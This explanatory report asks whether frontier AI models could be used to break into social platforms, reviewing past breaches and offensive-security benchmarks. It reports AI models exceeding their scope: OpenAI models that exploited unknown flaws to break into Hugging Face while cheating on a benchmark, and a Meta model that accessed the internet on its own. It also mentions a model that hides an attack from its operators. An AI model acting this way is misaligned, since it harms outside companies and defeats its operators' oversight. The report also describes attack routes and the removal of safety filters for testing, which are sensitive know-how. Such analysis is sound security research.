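# Could someone use a frontier AI model to break into a major social platform? The scenario, the tests and the limits on access

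## What would it mean to compromise a social platform with an AI model?

Social platforms such as Instagram, Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) hold the accounts, private messages and personal details of a large part of the world's population. Politicians, companies and emergency services use them to address the public. Intruders broke into such platforms long before AI models could help them. The newer question is whether someone could do it with a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time.

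The question became pressing in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from the general public. Anthropic called this a "watershed moment for security", while others suspected marketing. Since then, people have used the scenario of a break-in at a major platform both as an example of what might go wrong and as a way to judge how capable the models are.

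### The scenario

There seems to be no standard version of the scenario, only a set of loose claims, most of them about computers in general. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #2*, wrote that Anthropic had held the ability to "hack into basically anything". *How scary is Claude Mythos?* describes an AI that can "break into almost any computer on Earth". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described agents that penetrate corporate, government and municipal systems. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who was more sceptical, quoted the columnist Thomas Friedman in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* as claiming that a widely available Mythos would let every criminal, terrorist organisation and small country hack major infrastructure.

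In a rough composite scenario, the attacker of a social platform is a criminal after money, a group working for a state, or an amateur with a grudge. The attacker has access to a strong model, connects it to software tools, and gives it a target platform and an aim. The model looks for a way in, writes whatever code it needs, and works from the first foothold towards the aim. The attacker pays for the computing, supplies accounts and servers, steps in when the model gets stuck, and decides what to do with the access.

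*Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems with Advanced Persistent Threats*, a 2023 fellowship report, roughly estimates that a model attacking a high-value target would be taking over at least 10,000 hours of skilled human work. The estimate uses state-linked hacking groups for comparison, and its basis is thin. For SolarWinds, a Russian espionage campaign of 2019 and 2020 that reached several US government departments, the report assumes that 200 hackers worked 40-hour weeks for eight weeks, or 64,000 hours in total. The 10,000-hour figure relies on the writer's intuition about how long it takes to acquire a global network of servers.

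The calendar time of an attack is then the workload divided by N × V × F, where N is the number of agents, V is their speed relative to a human, and F is the share of their actions that goes into the attack. F is there because the fellowship report worries about a model that hides an attack from its own operators. A human attacker has no reason to hold the model back, so F is 1, and ten agents at ten times human speed would need 100 hours. (The fellowship report's own table gives 100 hours for ten such agents with F at 0.01. That looks like a slip, since the formula makes it 10,000 hours, or about fourteen months.)

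This arithmetic holds only if agents match skilled humans at every part of the job and the work splits cleanly between them, and neither is safe to assume. The figure is also for government departments and critical infrastructure, and a social platform may take far less to compromise. The people who reached Twitter's internal tools in 2020, for example, did it by deceiving employees.

How much of the work a person must do depends on how reliable the model is. Bruce Schneier and David Lie, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, pointed out that a model that produces thousands of false alarms and broken attacks still needs skilled people to sort them, and that Anthropic had not published the false-alarm rate. They also expected Mythos to do worst on unusual software that differs from its training data, and an attacker who knows such software well could compensate for that weakness.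 A platform's private internal systems might well be unusual in this way, though Schneier and Lie's own examples include medical devices and regional banking software.

### The vocabulary of an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or in a procedure that lets someone do what they are not authorised to do. Instagram provided a clear example around the start of June 2026. Its owner, Meta, had let an AI support chatbot help users recover their accounts, and the chatbot would add a new email address to an account without properly checking who was asking. The Decoder explained that the process the chatbot used to make changes lacked this safeguard.

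An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses a vulnerability. The exploit in the Instagram case was barely technical. Attackers asked the chatbot to link the account to an address they controlled, then requested a password reset. Most exploits that people discuss in connection with Mythos are programs that are difficult to write.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that had no fix when someone found or used it. The flaw can be decades old. Mythos found a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

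The attack chain is the sequence of steps from first access to the attacker's final aim. In the SolarWinds campaign, the attackers tampered with a software company's updates, customers installed them, and the attackers then used that foothold to reach the customers' email. Writers also use "chaining" more narrowly, to mean combining several flaws into one exploit, which may cover only one step of the attack chain. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* uses this narrower sense when it describes Mythos finding perhaps five vulnerabilities in one piece of software and joining them into a single attack.

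Social engineering means getting access by deceiving people or support processes instead of defeating software. The 2020 Twitter intruders deceived staff. The Instagram attackers also used social engineering, although they deceived a support chatbot rather than a person.

An AI agent is a model that takes many steps towards a goal by running commands, writing code and using tools. A conventional chatbot can suggest where a program might have a bug. Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?* (2026) describes how an agent can also write code to test the suggestion, run it, and revise it when it fails.

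A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Anthropic used a simple one for much of its bug-hunting, giving each copy of Mythos a project with its source code and telling it to focus on one file. Harnesses can also be elaborate, and when several models work together, the harness coordinates them.

The harness matters because it may weaken the link between the scenario and frontier models. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argued that smaller, cheaper models with sophisticated harnesses can equal frontier ones. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), went further and offered the hunch that an open-weight model from 2025, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, could hack into most networks with a suitable harness. The security company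 Aisle provided firmer evidence by reproducing many of Anthropic's published bug finds with smaller models, but thezvi objected that finding a bug somebody has already announced is much easier than finding a new one.

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than without one. It accounts for nearly all of a result Anthropic reported, in which engineers at the company with no formal security training asked Mythos for a serious flaw in the evening and found a complete, working exploit the next morning.

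### Five things "compromise" could mean

"They hacked Instagram" can mean anything from stealing one password to controlling the company's machines. This section distinguishes five outcomes, in rough order of severity.

1. Takeover of a single account. The attacker can post as the owner and read the owner's private messages. Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) listed a dormant Obama White House page, the retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official among the Instagram victims. Someone used the Obama page for pro-Iran posts, according to OODA Loop's *The Meta hack shows there’s more to AI security than Mythos*. The stakes depend on whose account it is. The White House once told the public to treat Donald Trump's tweets as official statements, so a forged one could have passed for policy. A false announcement from a large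 company's account could move its share price before anyone corrected it.

2. Mass account takeover. Here the attacker has a method that works again and again, which allows fraud on a large scale or the same false story from thousands of accounts that people already trust. The Instagram flaw belongs here as well. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts*, drawing on the New York Times, gave about 34,000 affected accounts, of which attackers allegedly compromised roughly 20,000. The platform's own systems can stay closed throughout: Krebs on Security (2026) relayed a security blog's report that nobody had breached a back-end database.

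3. Control of staff tools. Employees need internal software to manage other people's accounts, and whoever controls it no longer has to attack users individually. The Twitter intruders of 2020 posted a bitcoin scam from high-profile accounts this way. A more patient attacker could lock a weather service or a police force out of its account during an emergency, when the silence would do the most harm.

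4. Theft of user data. The attacker copies messages, phone numbers, internet addresses or birth dates and may post nothing at all, so victims can remain unaware for a long time. Blackmail is one use. Unmasking anonymous critics is another: Saudi agents allegedly obtained data on more than 6,000 Twitter accounts in 2014 and 2015, and human rights groups suspect a connection with later detentions of activists.

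5. Control of production servers, the machines that run the live service. Depending on how far the control extends, an attacker could do everything above, change what users see, or shut the service down. The nearest case involving AI comes from a different sort of platform. In July 2026 models belonging to OpenAI got into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's HuggingFace breach heralds an unprecedented age of AI cyber warfare* reported.

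The order is only rough. One head of state's account may matter more than 20,000 ordinary ones, and a stolen archive of private messages could do more lasting damage than an afternoon of access to the staff tools. The outcomes also overlap, since the Instagram takeovers exposed email addresses, phone numbers and birth dates. Severity doesn't track technical skill either. Attackers took over thousands of accounts by typing requests into a support chat, and in that episode an AI system was the target. Nothing in the published reports suggests that the attackers needed a powerful model of their own.

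Abusing a platform is different from breaching it. Someone who runs a thousand fake accounts, floods a hashtag or spreads AI-written propaganda is using the same features as any account holder, on a larger scale and usually against the rules, without gaining unauthorised control of anything. Such campaigns can do harm, and the same actor may well combine them with hacking, as the Iranian government did during the 2024 US election. But a convincing fake account is evidence of how well a model writes, and has little bearing on whether the model could get past a platform's defences.

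### Adviser, worker or lone operator

An attacker who "used AI" may have had it do a little of the work or most of it. At the low end, the model advises and a person carries out every step. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) tested this arrangement with the models of its day. Novices got to working code and commands faster, but they were poorly equipped to notice when the model had made something up. The result is old for this field, but the weakness is general, because how much an adviser's mistakes matter depends on how well the user can catch them.

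At the middle level of autonomy, the model does most of the work under a person's direction. At the next level up, it works alone once it has a goal. Models have exploited one flaw in the FreeBSD operating system at both levels. An independent research company showed that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model, could exploit it with human guidance. Mythos found the same flaw and produced a working exploit after several hours, with no human involvement after the initial request. The two results are technically similar, but the second didn't require an expert, and Friedman's fear about "every criminal actor" depends on attackers not needing one.

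Even a model that runs alone has usually started from somebody's instruction. Anthropic's staff chose the FreeBSD code, supplied the harness and asked for exploits. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had set a cybersecurity benchmark but had not asked for a break-in at another company. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the models used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities across the two companies' systems while trying to cheat on the benchmark.

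Headlines make this even less clear. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reported that a Meta model accessed the internet "on its own", whereas Live Science traced the access to a misconfigured test environment. Both accounts can be true, because the model took the steps without a human directing each one, but people had misconfigured the environment that gave it access.

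Forecasting questions about AI-enabled attacks can blur differences in how much of the work the AI did. One question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, about attacks by state actors, would count credible reports of either an "AI-assisted" or an "AI-orchestrated" attack, provided the wording indicated substantial use of AI. That rule is sensible for settling a forecast but too coarse for the platform scenario, because an attack by an expert who saved a week by using a model and one by an amateur who left a model running overnight imply very different things about what models can do.

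### Why people treat it as a test

The scenario is appealing as a test partly because large platforms employ professional security teams and face constant attack, so a success could not be put down to weak defences. The attacker also has to find a way in, get past any further defences and reach something valuable, whereas many laboratory tests pose one isolated puzzle. The public would probably see the result, and could understand a hijacked presidential account or a dead website without a benchmark score. thezvi made a related case for unknown bugs in real software, calling them the "ultimate real world tests" because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. Sceptics treat the absence of visible results as a reason for doubt. One reader commenting on Schneier and Lie's essay saw no flood of critical flaws getting patched, and concluded that there was no evidence for the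 claims about Mythos.

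## How have social platforms been compromised so far?

The best-documented break-ins at social platforms date from 2005 to October 2026, and no public evidence shows that an attacker relied on an AI model in any of them. They still help us judge the AI scenario because they show how much skill a break-in has taken. The attackers got in by four routes: a flaw in the platform's software, a deceived employee, a support process that handed over accounts, and an outside supplier.

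### Software flaws: MySpace in 2005 and Facebook in 2018

In October 2005, Samy Kamkar, then 19, released a worm on MySpace, one of the largest social networks in the world at the time. A worm is a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. MySpace let members decorate their profiles with code and tried to filter out anything dangerous, but Kamkar found gaps in the filter. Anyone who viewed his profile while logged in ran his code without knowing it. The code sent Kamkar a friend request, added a line to the visitor's profile calling Kamkar a hero, and copied itself to that profile to infect the next person who viewed it.

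Within about 20 hours the worm had run on more than a million accounts, and MySpace took the whole site offline to remove it. Kamkar seems to have meant it as a prank, though he later pleaded guilty to a felony and received probation. Finding the gaps took real skill, but one teenager was able to do it. Each infected profile passed the worm on to its visitors, so he didn't have to attack every account himself.

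The Facebook breach of September 2018 also spread from account to account, but through a flaw that was much harder to spot. The attackers were after access tokens, digital keys that keep people logged in without retyping their password. The flaw involved "View As", a feature that showed users how their profile looked to somebody else. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which regulates Meta's handling of personal data in the EU, traced the breach to a video upload function that Facebook had introduced in July 2017. When that function appeared inside "View As", it could produce a token for the person whose view Facebook was imitating, instead of the user. Whoever held the token could then use that person's account. In a notice to its users, Facebook blamed a "complex interaction of three bugs", which suggests that no single bug would have been enough.

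Facebook's *An Update on the Security Issue* (2018) describes how the theft spread from a set of accounts the attackers already controlled. They used an automated technique to collect the tokens of those accounts' friends, then of friends of friends, until they had reached about 400,000 people. From there they reached about 30 million.

Facebook noticed an unusual spike in activity on 14 September but did not recognise it as an attack until 25 September, according to Rosen (2018), the company's vice president of product management. Staff closed the flaw within two days and reset the stolen tokens so they no longer worked. The attack therefore lasted about two weeks, though the flaw had been in the live product for about fourteen months.

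The reported size of the breach changed several times. Rosen's *Security Update* (2018) gave a figure of almost 50 million accounts. According to his *Facebook Login Update* (2018), the company reset tokens for 90 million accounts because it included another 40 million that somebody had looked up through "View As" in the past year. The estimate of stolen tokens then fell to 30 million. The Star's *Ireland fines Meta €251mil over Facebook hacks* (2024) gives about 29 million, including three million in the EU. This figure is lower because it leaves out about one million accounts from which, Facebook reported, the attackers had taken no information.

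The attackers could have posted as any of these people, but Facebook described only data collection. They took names and contact details from about half of the victims, and from most of the others they also took details such as birth dates, religion and recent searches. Facebook did not name the attackers, because the FBI had asked it not to discuss them, so their skill has to be inferred from the flaw. Noticing that three bugs in separate features could be combined to gain access, and then automating the theft at that scale, takes patience and a close understanding of the product. Of all the cases here, this one is closest to what people seem to imagine when they talk about a model hacking a platform.

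### Deceived staff: Twitter in 2020

The people who hijacked Twitter in July 2020 got in by phoning its employees. The New York Department of Financial Services, a state regulator, investigated and found that the callers had posed as a support team, as CyberScoop's *New York regulator faults Twitter for lax security measures* reported. Twitter's staff were working from home because of the pandemic and connected to the company through a VPN, an encrypted link that often had problems, so a call offering to fix it was believable. The callers steered employees to a fake login page that captured their VPN credentials, according to CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began With Stolen VPN Credentials*. Some employees found the calls suspicious and reported them, but others were fooled.

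Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) explains that some of the employees who were deceived first did not have permission to manage users' accounts. The intruders used these employees' credentials to look around the internal systems and learn how the company worked, and from this they learned which employees to deceive next. They also got past Twitter's two-factor protections, which require a second proof of identity on top of a password. Once they had access to the support tools, they targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45, opened the private inboxes of 36 and downloaded the full data of seven.

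The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Individuals Charged For Alleged Roles In Twitter Hack* describes the attack as "a combination of technical breaches and social engineering", though nearly all the public detail concerns the social engineering. Tweets from hijacked accounts, including those of Barack Obama and Bill Gates, promised to double any bitcoin that people sent. They drew more than 400 transfers, worth over $100,000 in total. The group also sold access to accounts. One buyer, Joseph O'Connor, agreed to pay $10,000 for one account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.K. Citizen Extradited and Pleads Guilty to Cyber Crime Offenses*.

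The organiser, Graham Ivan Clark, was 17 when he was arrested. He pleaded guilty and accepted three years in a juvenile facility, according to CyberScoop's *Twitter hacker pleads guilty, sentenced to 3 years*. Prosecutors also charged a 19-year-old and a 22-year-old. O'Connor later received five years, but that sentence also covered other crimes, including a cryptocurrency theft and stalking, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.K. Citizen Sentenced To Five Years In Prison For Cybercrime Offenses*. The Washington Times (2020) quoted the New York regulator's conclusion that "unsophisticated cybercriminals" had done extraordinary damage. The regulator put much of the blame on Twitter, which had not tightened its security when people started working from home.

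Twitter dates the phone calls to 15 July, the day of the scam, while the Justice Department dates the first unauthorised access to "early July". Even if five people had worked ten hours a day from 1 to 15 July, the attack would have taken 750 hours, less than a tenth of the 10,000 hours that the 2023 fellowship report estimated for an attack on a high-value target.

Twitter noticed and ended the attack on the same day. Its staff revoked access to internal systems, locked accounts with recently changed passwords, and stopped many other users from tweeting until late that evening. For weeks afterwards, the company answered ordinary support requests more slowly because it had cut back employees' access to internal tools.

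### A support process: Instagram in 2026

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, explains what went wrong with Instagram's AI support assistant. The system was supposed to send a password reset link only to the email address on file, but it did not check the address properly and sent links to whatever address the requester supplied. This differs slightly from press reports that the chatbot first replaced the address on the account.

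The accounts also differ on two-factor authentication. Meta told Nebraska that an attacker could log in with the new password only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, relayed a report by the news site 404 Media that changing the email address had let attackers complete the second check as well. Meta has the logs and had good reason to be careful in a letter to a state attorney general, but it also has a strong incentive to make the flaw look narrow.

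According to press reports, about 34,000 accounts were affected, and roughly 20,000 of those were compromised. The second figure is well supported. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists Meta's own total of 20,225 people. In a letter to Nebraska about 37 users there, Meta said it counted people whose password somebody had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Meta called the result an upper bound because some of those resets may have been the real owners getting back in. If Meta counted the same way nationally, 20,225 is also an upper bound.

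It is unclear from Meta's notices what happened to the remaining 14,000 or so users. Some may be people whose password an attacker reset but whose second check kept the attacker out, which would fit how Meta counted. But Android Authority, citing the New York Times, reported that thousands more users had their usernames changed or temporarily lost control of their profiles, which sounds like more than a failed attempt.

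Meta said the breach began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, 44 days later. Telegram messages reviewed by 404 Media suggested that hackers had known about the flaw for several months. Meta only announced the assistant in March, so if the flaw arrived with it, they couldn't have known for much more than two or three months. Meanwhile, people were offering access to prominent accounts for small sums.

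Meta says it switched the tool off on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links, and made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity before logging in again. Three days later, Hutchinson (2026), in *Hackers continue to exploit Meta’s AI agents*, cited reports that the trick still worked. Both accounts can be true only if attackers had found a second way in. That is at least conceivable, since Meta told Nebraska it was reviewing similar recovery processes across its platforms.

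In this case the AI was part of the platform's weak point rather than the attackers' tool, although Meta insisted that the assistant itself "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate piece of code. Meta has an interest in defending the assistant because it is investing heavily in AI support, but its claim is plausible. Comparing two email addresses is ordinary programming, and a plain web form missing the same check would have sent out the same links. The assistant probably increased the volume of abuse. Android Authority noted that one human agent might approve a fraudulent request by mistake, while an automated system repeats the mistake around the clock for anyone who finds out how to ask.

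### Outside suppliers: Discord and the phone companies

Much of what happens on Discord, a chat platform, depends on other companies. In autumn 2025 an intruder compromised 5CA, a firm that helped with Discord's customer support. Photos of government identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users may have leaked, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). The users had sent them in to appeal decisions about their age. Discord stressed that this was "not a breach of Discord", which is accurate but probably doesn't reassure users whose photos leaked.

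A larger case followed a year later. Double Counter is a bot, an automated helper that more than 600,000 communities had installed to verify their members and catch people using second accounts. Cybernews' *Hackers take over Discord security bot*, drawing on an account from the company behind the bot, reports that the attacker started on 3 October 2026 with an abandoned server left over from the company's previous hosting arrangement. A flaw in an analytics tool on that server exposed an administrator's credentials. These still worked on the company's current cloud systems, where the attacker found the token the bot uses to identify itself to Discord.

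On 4 October, the attacker spent nearly six hours inside Double Counter's systems and took user IDs and usernames for about 28 million Discord accounts. The stolen data also included IP addresses and rough locations for about 27 million of those accounts, and email addresses for about one million. Together, these details could help someone identify the person behind an anonymous account. The attacker also ran up $7,316 in card charges, mostly on Double Counter's card, and used the bot to advertise in about 50 large communities. The attacker did not reach a second database, covering about 58 million users, which Double Counter kept in separate storage.

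It is hard to tell how skilled this attacker was. Gameblog's *Un simple bot Discord a exposé jusqu'à 28 millions d'identifiants* (2026) relayed a claim by the site French Breaches that the breach began with a compromise of the analytics software, Metabase, in the summer of 2026. The same compromise had reportedly enabled an attack on France's national cybersecurity agency. If so, the attacker may have reused a way in that others had already found. Moving from the old server to the cloud, and from there to the bot, took some competence, but it depended mostly on Double Counter's failure to shut down that server.

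Double Counter says it has contained the attack. Discord blocked new installations of the bot while it investigated, and confirmed that its own infrastructure was unaffected. Users can't easily protect themselves against this kind of breach, because they may not know that the supplier has their data. One of the people affected told Gameblog that he hadn't expected his data to be included.

Phone companies are also suppliers of a sort, because platforms often treat control of a phone number as proof of identity. In a SIM swap, an attacker gets the victim's number moved to a SIM card the attacker holds, and then receives the victim's calls and messages. O'Connor and his associates took over a public figure's Snapchat account this way in 2019 and a TikTok account with millions of followers in 2020. They used the first for blackmail and the second mostly to show off. Attackers still seek control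 of single accounts. *Microsoft’s X Account Hijacked in Clippy Crypto Scheme* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in early October that hackers had used Microsoft's account on X to promote a cryptocurrency scheme.

### The cases by route and outcome

The columns below are the five outcomes that "compromise" can mean. A case can appear more than once.

| Route | Single account | Mass account takeover | Staff tools | User data | Production servers |
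|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | | MySpace 2005 (over 1 million); Facebook 2018 (tokens for about 30 million) | | Facebook 2018 (about 29 million) | |
| Staff deceived | | | Twitter 2020 (130 accounts targeted) | Twitter 2020 (36 inboxes, 7 full downloads) | |
| Support process | | Instagram 2026 (up to 20,225) | | Instagram 2026 (messages and contact details exposed) | |
| Outside supplier | Snapchat 2019; TikTok 2020 | | | Discord's support contractor 2025 (about 70,000 ID photos); Double Counter 2026 (about 28 million) | Double Counter's own servers only |

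The last column has only one entry, and it is for a supplier. No outsider was shown to have controlled a major platform's production servers in any of these cases. Platforms may guard those servers better than anything else they have. Attackers may also seldom need them, since scammers who want a famous account and blackmailers who want private messages can get them more easily by other means.

The table's four routes don't cover Saudi Arabia's alleged access to Twitter data in 2014 and 2015, because the employees involved were allegedly working for the Saudis and nobody had to deceive them. The table can also include only breaches that were discovered and made public. A state that quietly copies messages may go unnoticed, unlike a worm that writes its author's name on a million profiles, so the record probably overrepresents conspicuous attackers and may understate how often skilled ones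 succeed.

### How much skill the attackers needed

The number of victims is a poor guide to the attacker's skill. Attackers needed only phone calls and a fake login page at Twitter, and only typed requests at Instagram. The Double Counter attacker obtained data on nearly as many accounts as the Facebook attackers did, but from a much easier target. Only the MySpace and Facebook cases clearly required someone to find a new flaw in a platform's own code.

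This limits what anyone could conclude from a future headline about an AI-assisted breach. A model might have written or translated a phone script, or sorted through a list of employees. That could help an attacker, but it wouldn't show that the model can find or exploit software flaws. A breach like Facebook's would be much better evidence, if someone could establish that the model found the combination of bugs without a person directing it to them.

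Establishing how the attackers got in would take time. Twitter published its fullest account of the phone calls fifteen days after the attack, and the New York regulator took three months. The Irish regulator's decision on Facebook came more than six years after the breach. The route might well be unknown in the first days, when people would be drawing their conclusions about AI.

The cases also weaken the argument that a successful attack on a large platform couldn't be blamed on weak defences. These companies had professional security teams, but a teenager could still get into Twitter's internal tools by posing as the help desk. Eight years after the "View As" breach, Meta released a recovery tool that didn't check whether two email addresses matched.

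## How is a model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws measured?

After a real breach, it can be hard to tell how much of the work a model did. In a laboratory test, the testers choose the target and record what the model does. Some tests, called cyber ranges, cover a whole attack chain on a simulated network, but most cover a single skill, such as finding a vulnerability or turning a known one into a working exploit.

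### How a test is built

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026), for example, is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) built from 898 known vulnerabilities in real software. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system that many servers run). For each task, the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has to build an exploit that runs code on the target without permission.

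Each model works inside a standard coding harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, with no special software for writing exploits. The model can attack a separate target machine repeatedly and reset the machine when something breaks.

The testers hide a secret string, called a flag, where the model can't read it without breaking in. A correct flag shows that the model ran unauthorised code. A second AI agent then reads the record of the run and judges whether the model used the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, captured 210 flags, 120 through the assigned flaw and the rest by another route. Wang and colleagues count only the 120, which is sensible for comparing models on the same problem, although all 210 break-ins would be useful to an attacker.

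Mythos Preview came first, with 157 successes, but the conditions differed from those for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, and only a Claude-based judge checked its results. Human experts reviewed a sample of 58 runs and found that the Claude-based judge had wrongly accepted two exploits of unrelated bugs, while a judge based on GPT-5.5 had made no mistakes. Mythos Preview led by 37 tasks, so it would probably still be ahead without these differences.

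The testers also have to decide when to stop the model. ExploitGym allowed one two-hour attempt per task. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, object that a time limit penalises models whose providers have slow servers, and that a spending limit penalises expensive models. Their benchmark allows 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. OpenAI, in its later ExploitGym runs, instead capped the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so two scores on the same benchmark can come from quite different amounts of work.

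A low score can also mean that the model gave up. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven ExploitGym tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15, because Opus 4.7 often judged early that a flaw was impossible to exploit. It may sometimes have been right, since some tasks have no known solution.

### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Developers usually put cyber classifiers around their models, which are separate systems that detect and block requests or outputs linked to cyber attacks. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, every exploit attempt failed. The filters stopped 88.2% of the runs before the model had used any tools, and the remaining runs never got past exploring the target.

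That result suggests the filters work, at least when nobody is trying to get around them, but it doesn't measure the model's skill. Testers switch the filters off to find out the most the model can do. This matters because an attacker might get past a filter or get an account without one. A developer also can't decide how strong its filters should be without knowing what the model can do when they are off.

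A model with its filters switched off is still trained to refuse harmful requests. GPT-5.4 still declined 36 ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds. To avoid such refusals, developers sometimes test a "helpful-only" version, which has had less of that training or none.

Such tests therefore measure a different product from the one most customers can use. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026, has the highest exploit scores in OpenAI's comparisons, but the generally available version refuses to write even a demonstration exploit, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

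### Capture-the-flag puzzles and saturation

Capture-the-flag puzzles come from competitions in which human hackers race to recover hidden flags. Cybench, a widely used set, contains 40 of these puzzles from four competitions. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models scored below 25% in late 2024, so most of the rise happened within about a year.

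Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that by April 2026 the model had solved all 35 of the Cybench puzzles Anthropic could run, in all ten attempts at each. A test is saturated when it can't distinguish a good model from a better one because both get full marks. Anthropic concluded that Cybench is no longer informative enough about frontier models. OpenAI retired its own capture-the-flag set for the same reason.

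Epoch AI argues that saturation also hid how far Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, since scores on many of the first benchmarks used to compare them were close to the maximum. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the models also got similar scores on a test where both were well below the maximum. The Decoder reported that on the hardest puzzles from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. These puzzles also covered cryptography and disguised malware, so a model could do well on them without being especially good at writing exploits.

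Irregular tests models on its own challenges, which it keeps private so that no model can learn the answers in advance. The best models scored near zero on the hard ones until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Astra has solved 20 of the 22 challenges in Irregular's current set, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its average success rate was 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but only 52% in evading detection, which an attacker facing a platform's security team would also need to do.

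### Finding flaws in real code

CyberGym tests models on 1,507 flaws that people had already found in real open-source software, rather than on puzzles with a deliberately planted solution. The model reads a general description of each flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. In *CyberGym* (2025), the best combination of model and harness triggered 22.0% of the flaws. Within about a year, Mythos Preview reached 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

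Finding a flaw that nobody knows about is harder, and OpenAI's Sandbox Bench comes closer to testing that. It has 22 targets modelled on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, and all but one of its vulnerabilities are zero-days. Astra broke 10 of the targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model, broke one.

OpenAI also told Astra to find new flaws in two widely used products, a browser and an operating-system kernel, and use them to break in. Human experts supervised but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. Astra had a working browser exploit after 29 hours, but the experts then realised their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the public version. The kernel exploit took less than 12 hours.

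Irregular's results are harder to reconcile with this. Its FrontierCyber test also uses real software and hardware, and Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, against 34 for Sol. One of the flaws Astra exploited would let anyone read and change data in a popular cloud database without logging in. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular may have given the model less time, or it may mean something stricter by "hardened". OpenAI has withheld the names of its two target products while the flaws may still be unpatched, so outsiders can't easily tell why the results differ.

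A bigger problem with applying these results to social platforms is that CyberGym mainly covers memory-safety flaws, which are mistakes in how a program written in C or C++ handles the computer's memory. *CyberGym* lists logic flaws and web applications as future work. The Facebook breach of 2018 and the Instagram breach of 2026 both involved logic flaws, in which the software granted access that its designers never meant to give. A CyberGym score doesn't show whether a model can find flaws like these, and a model that scored 100% could still miss them.

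The models also usually get the source code, but outsiders can't normally see a platform's private code. Memory flaws still matter to platforms because their servers run shared software and their employees use browsers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the browser exploit took effect when the browser opened a single file. Such an exploit could be one way into an employee's computer.

### A crash, a partial exploit and full control

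Making a program crash shows that a flaw is real. A crash may let an attacker interrupt a service, but it doesn't let them read anyone's messages. A partial exploit gives the attacker a useful ability, such as reading or changing some of the program's memory. With full control, the attacker can run any code they choose with the program's privileges.

ExploitBench, from May 2026, measures how far along this path a model gets. It uses 41 known V8 flaws and gives the model the patch that fixed each one as a hint. V8's normal defences stay on, including a sandbox that confines a misbehaving script to one region of memory. The path has 16 steps, and a program checks each one. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the program hides a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it.

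The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each stage, counting the best of three runs.

| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Partial control inside the sandbox | Access to memory outside it | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

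If the test had measured only whether a model could trigger the flaw, GPT-5.5 would have looked about three-quarters as good as Mythos Preview. But the test also measured whether a model could gain full control, and there Mythos Preview scored 18 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.

The harness affected the results, but none of the changes Lee and Brumley tried came close to closing the gap between weaker models and Mythos Preview. When they ran GPT-5.5 again in OpenAI's own harness, it gained full control with one flaw. Reminding models during the run to submit their work or keep going raised GPT-5.5's count for partial control from 13 to 22 but halved Gemini's from 16 to 8. A harness built specially for writing exploits might do better.

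Mythos Preview's runs cost about $204 each, or roughly $25,000 for three runs at each of the 41 flaws. That is about $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of the 41, so many attackers would find the price attractive.

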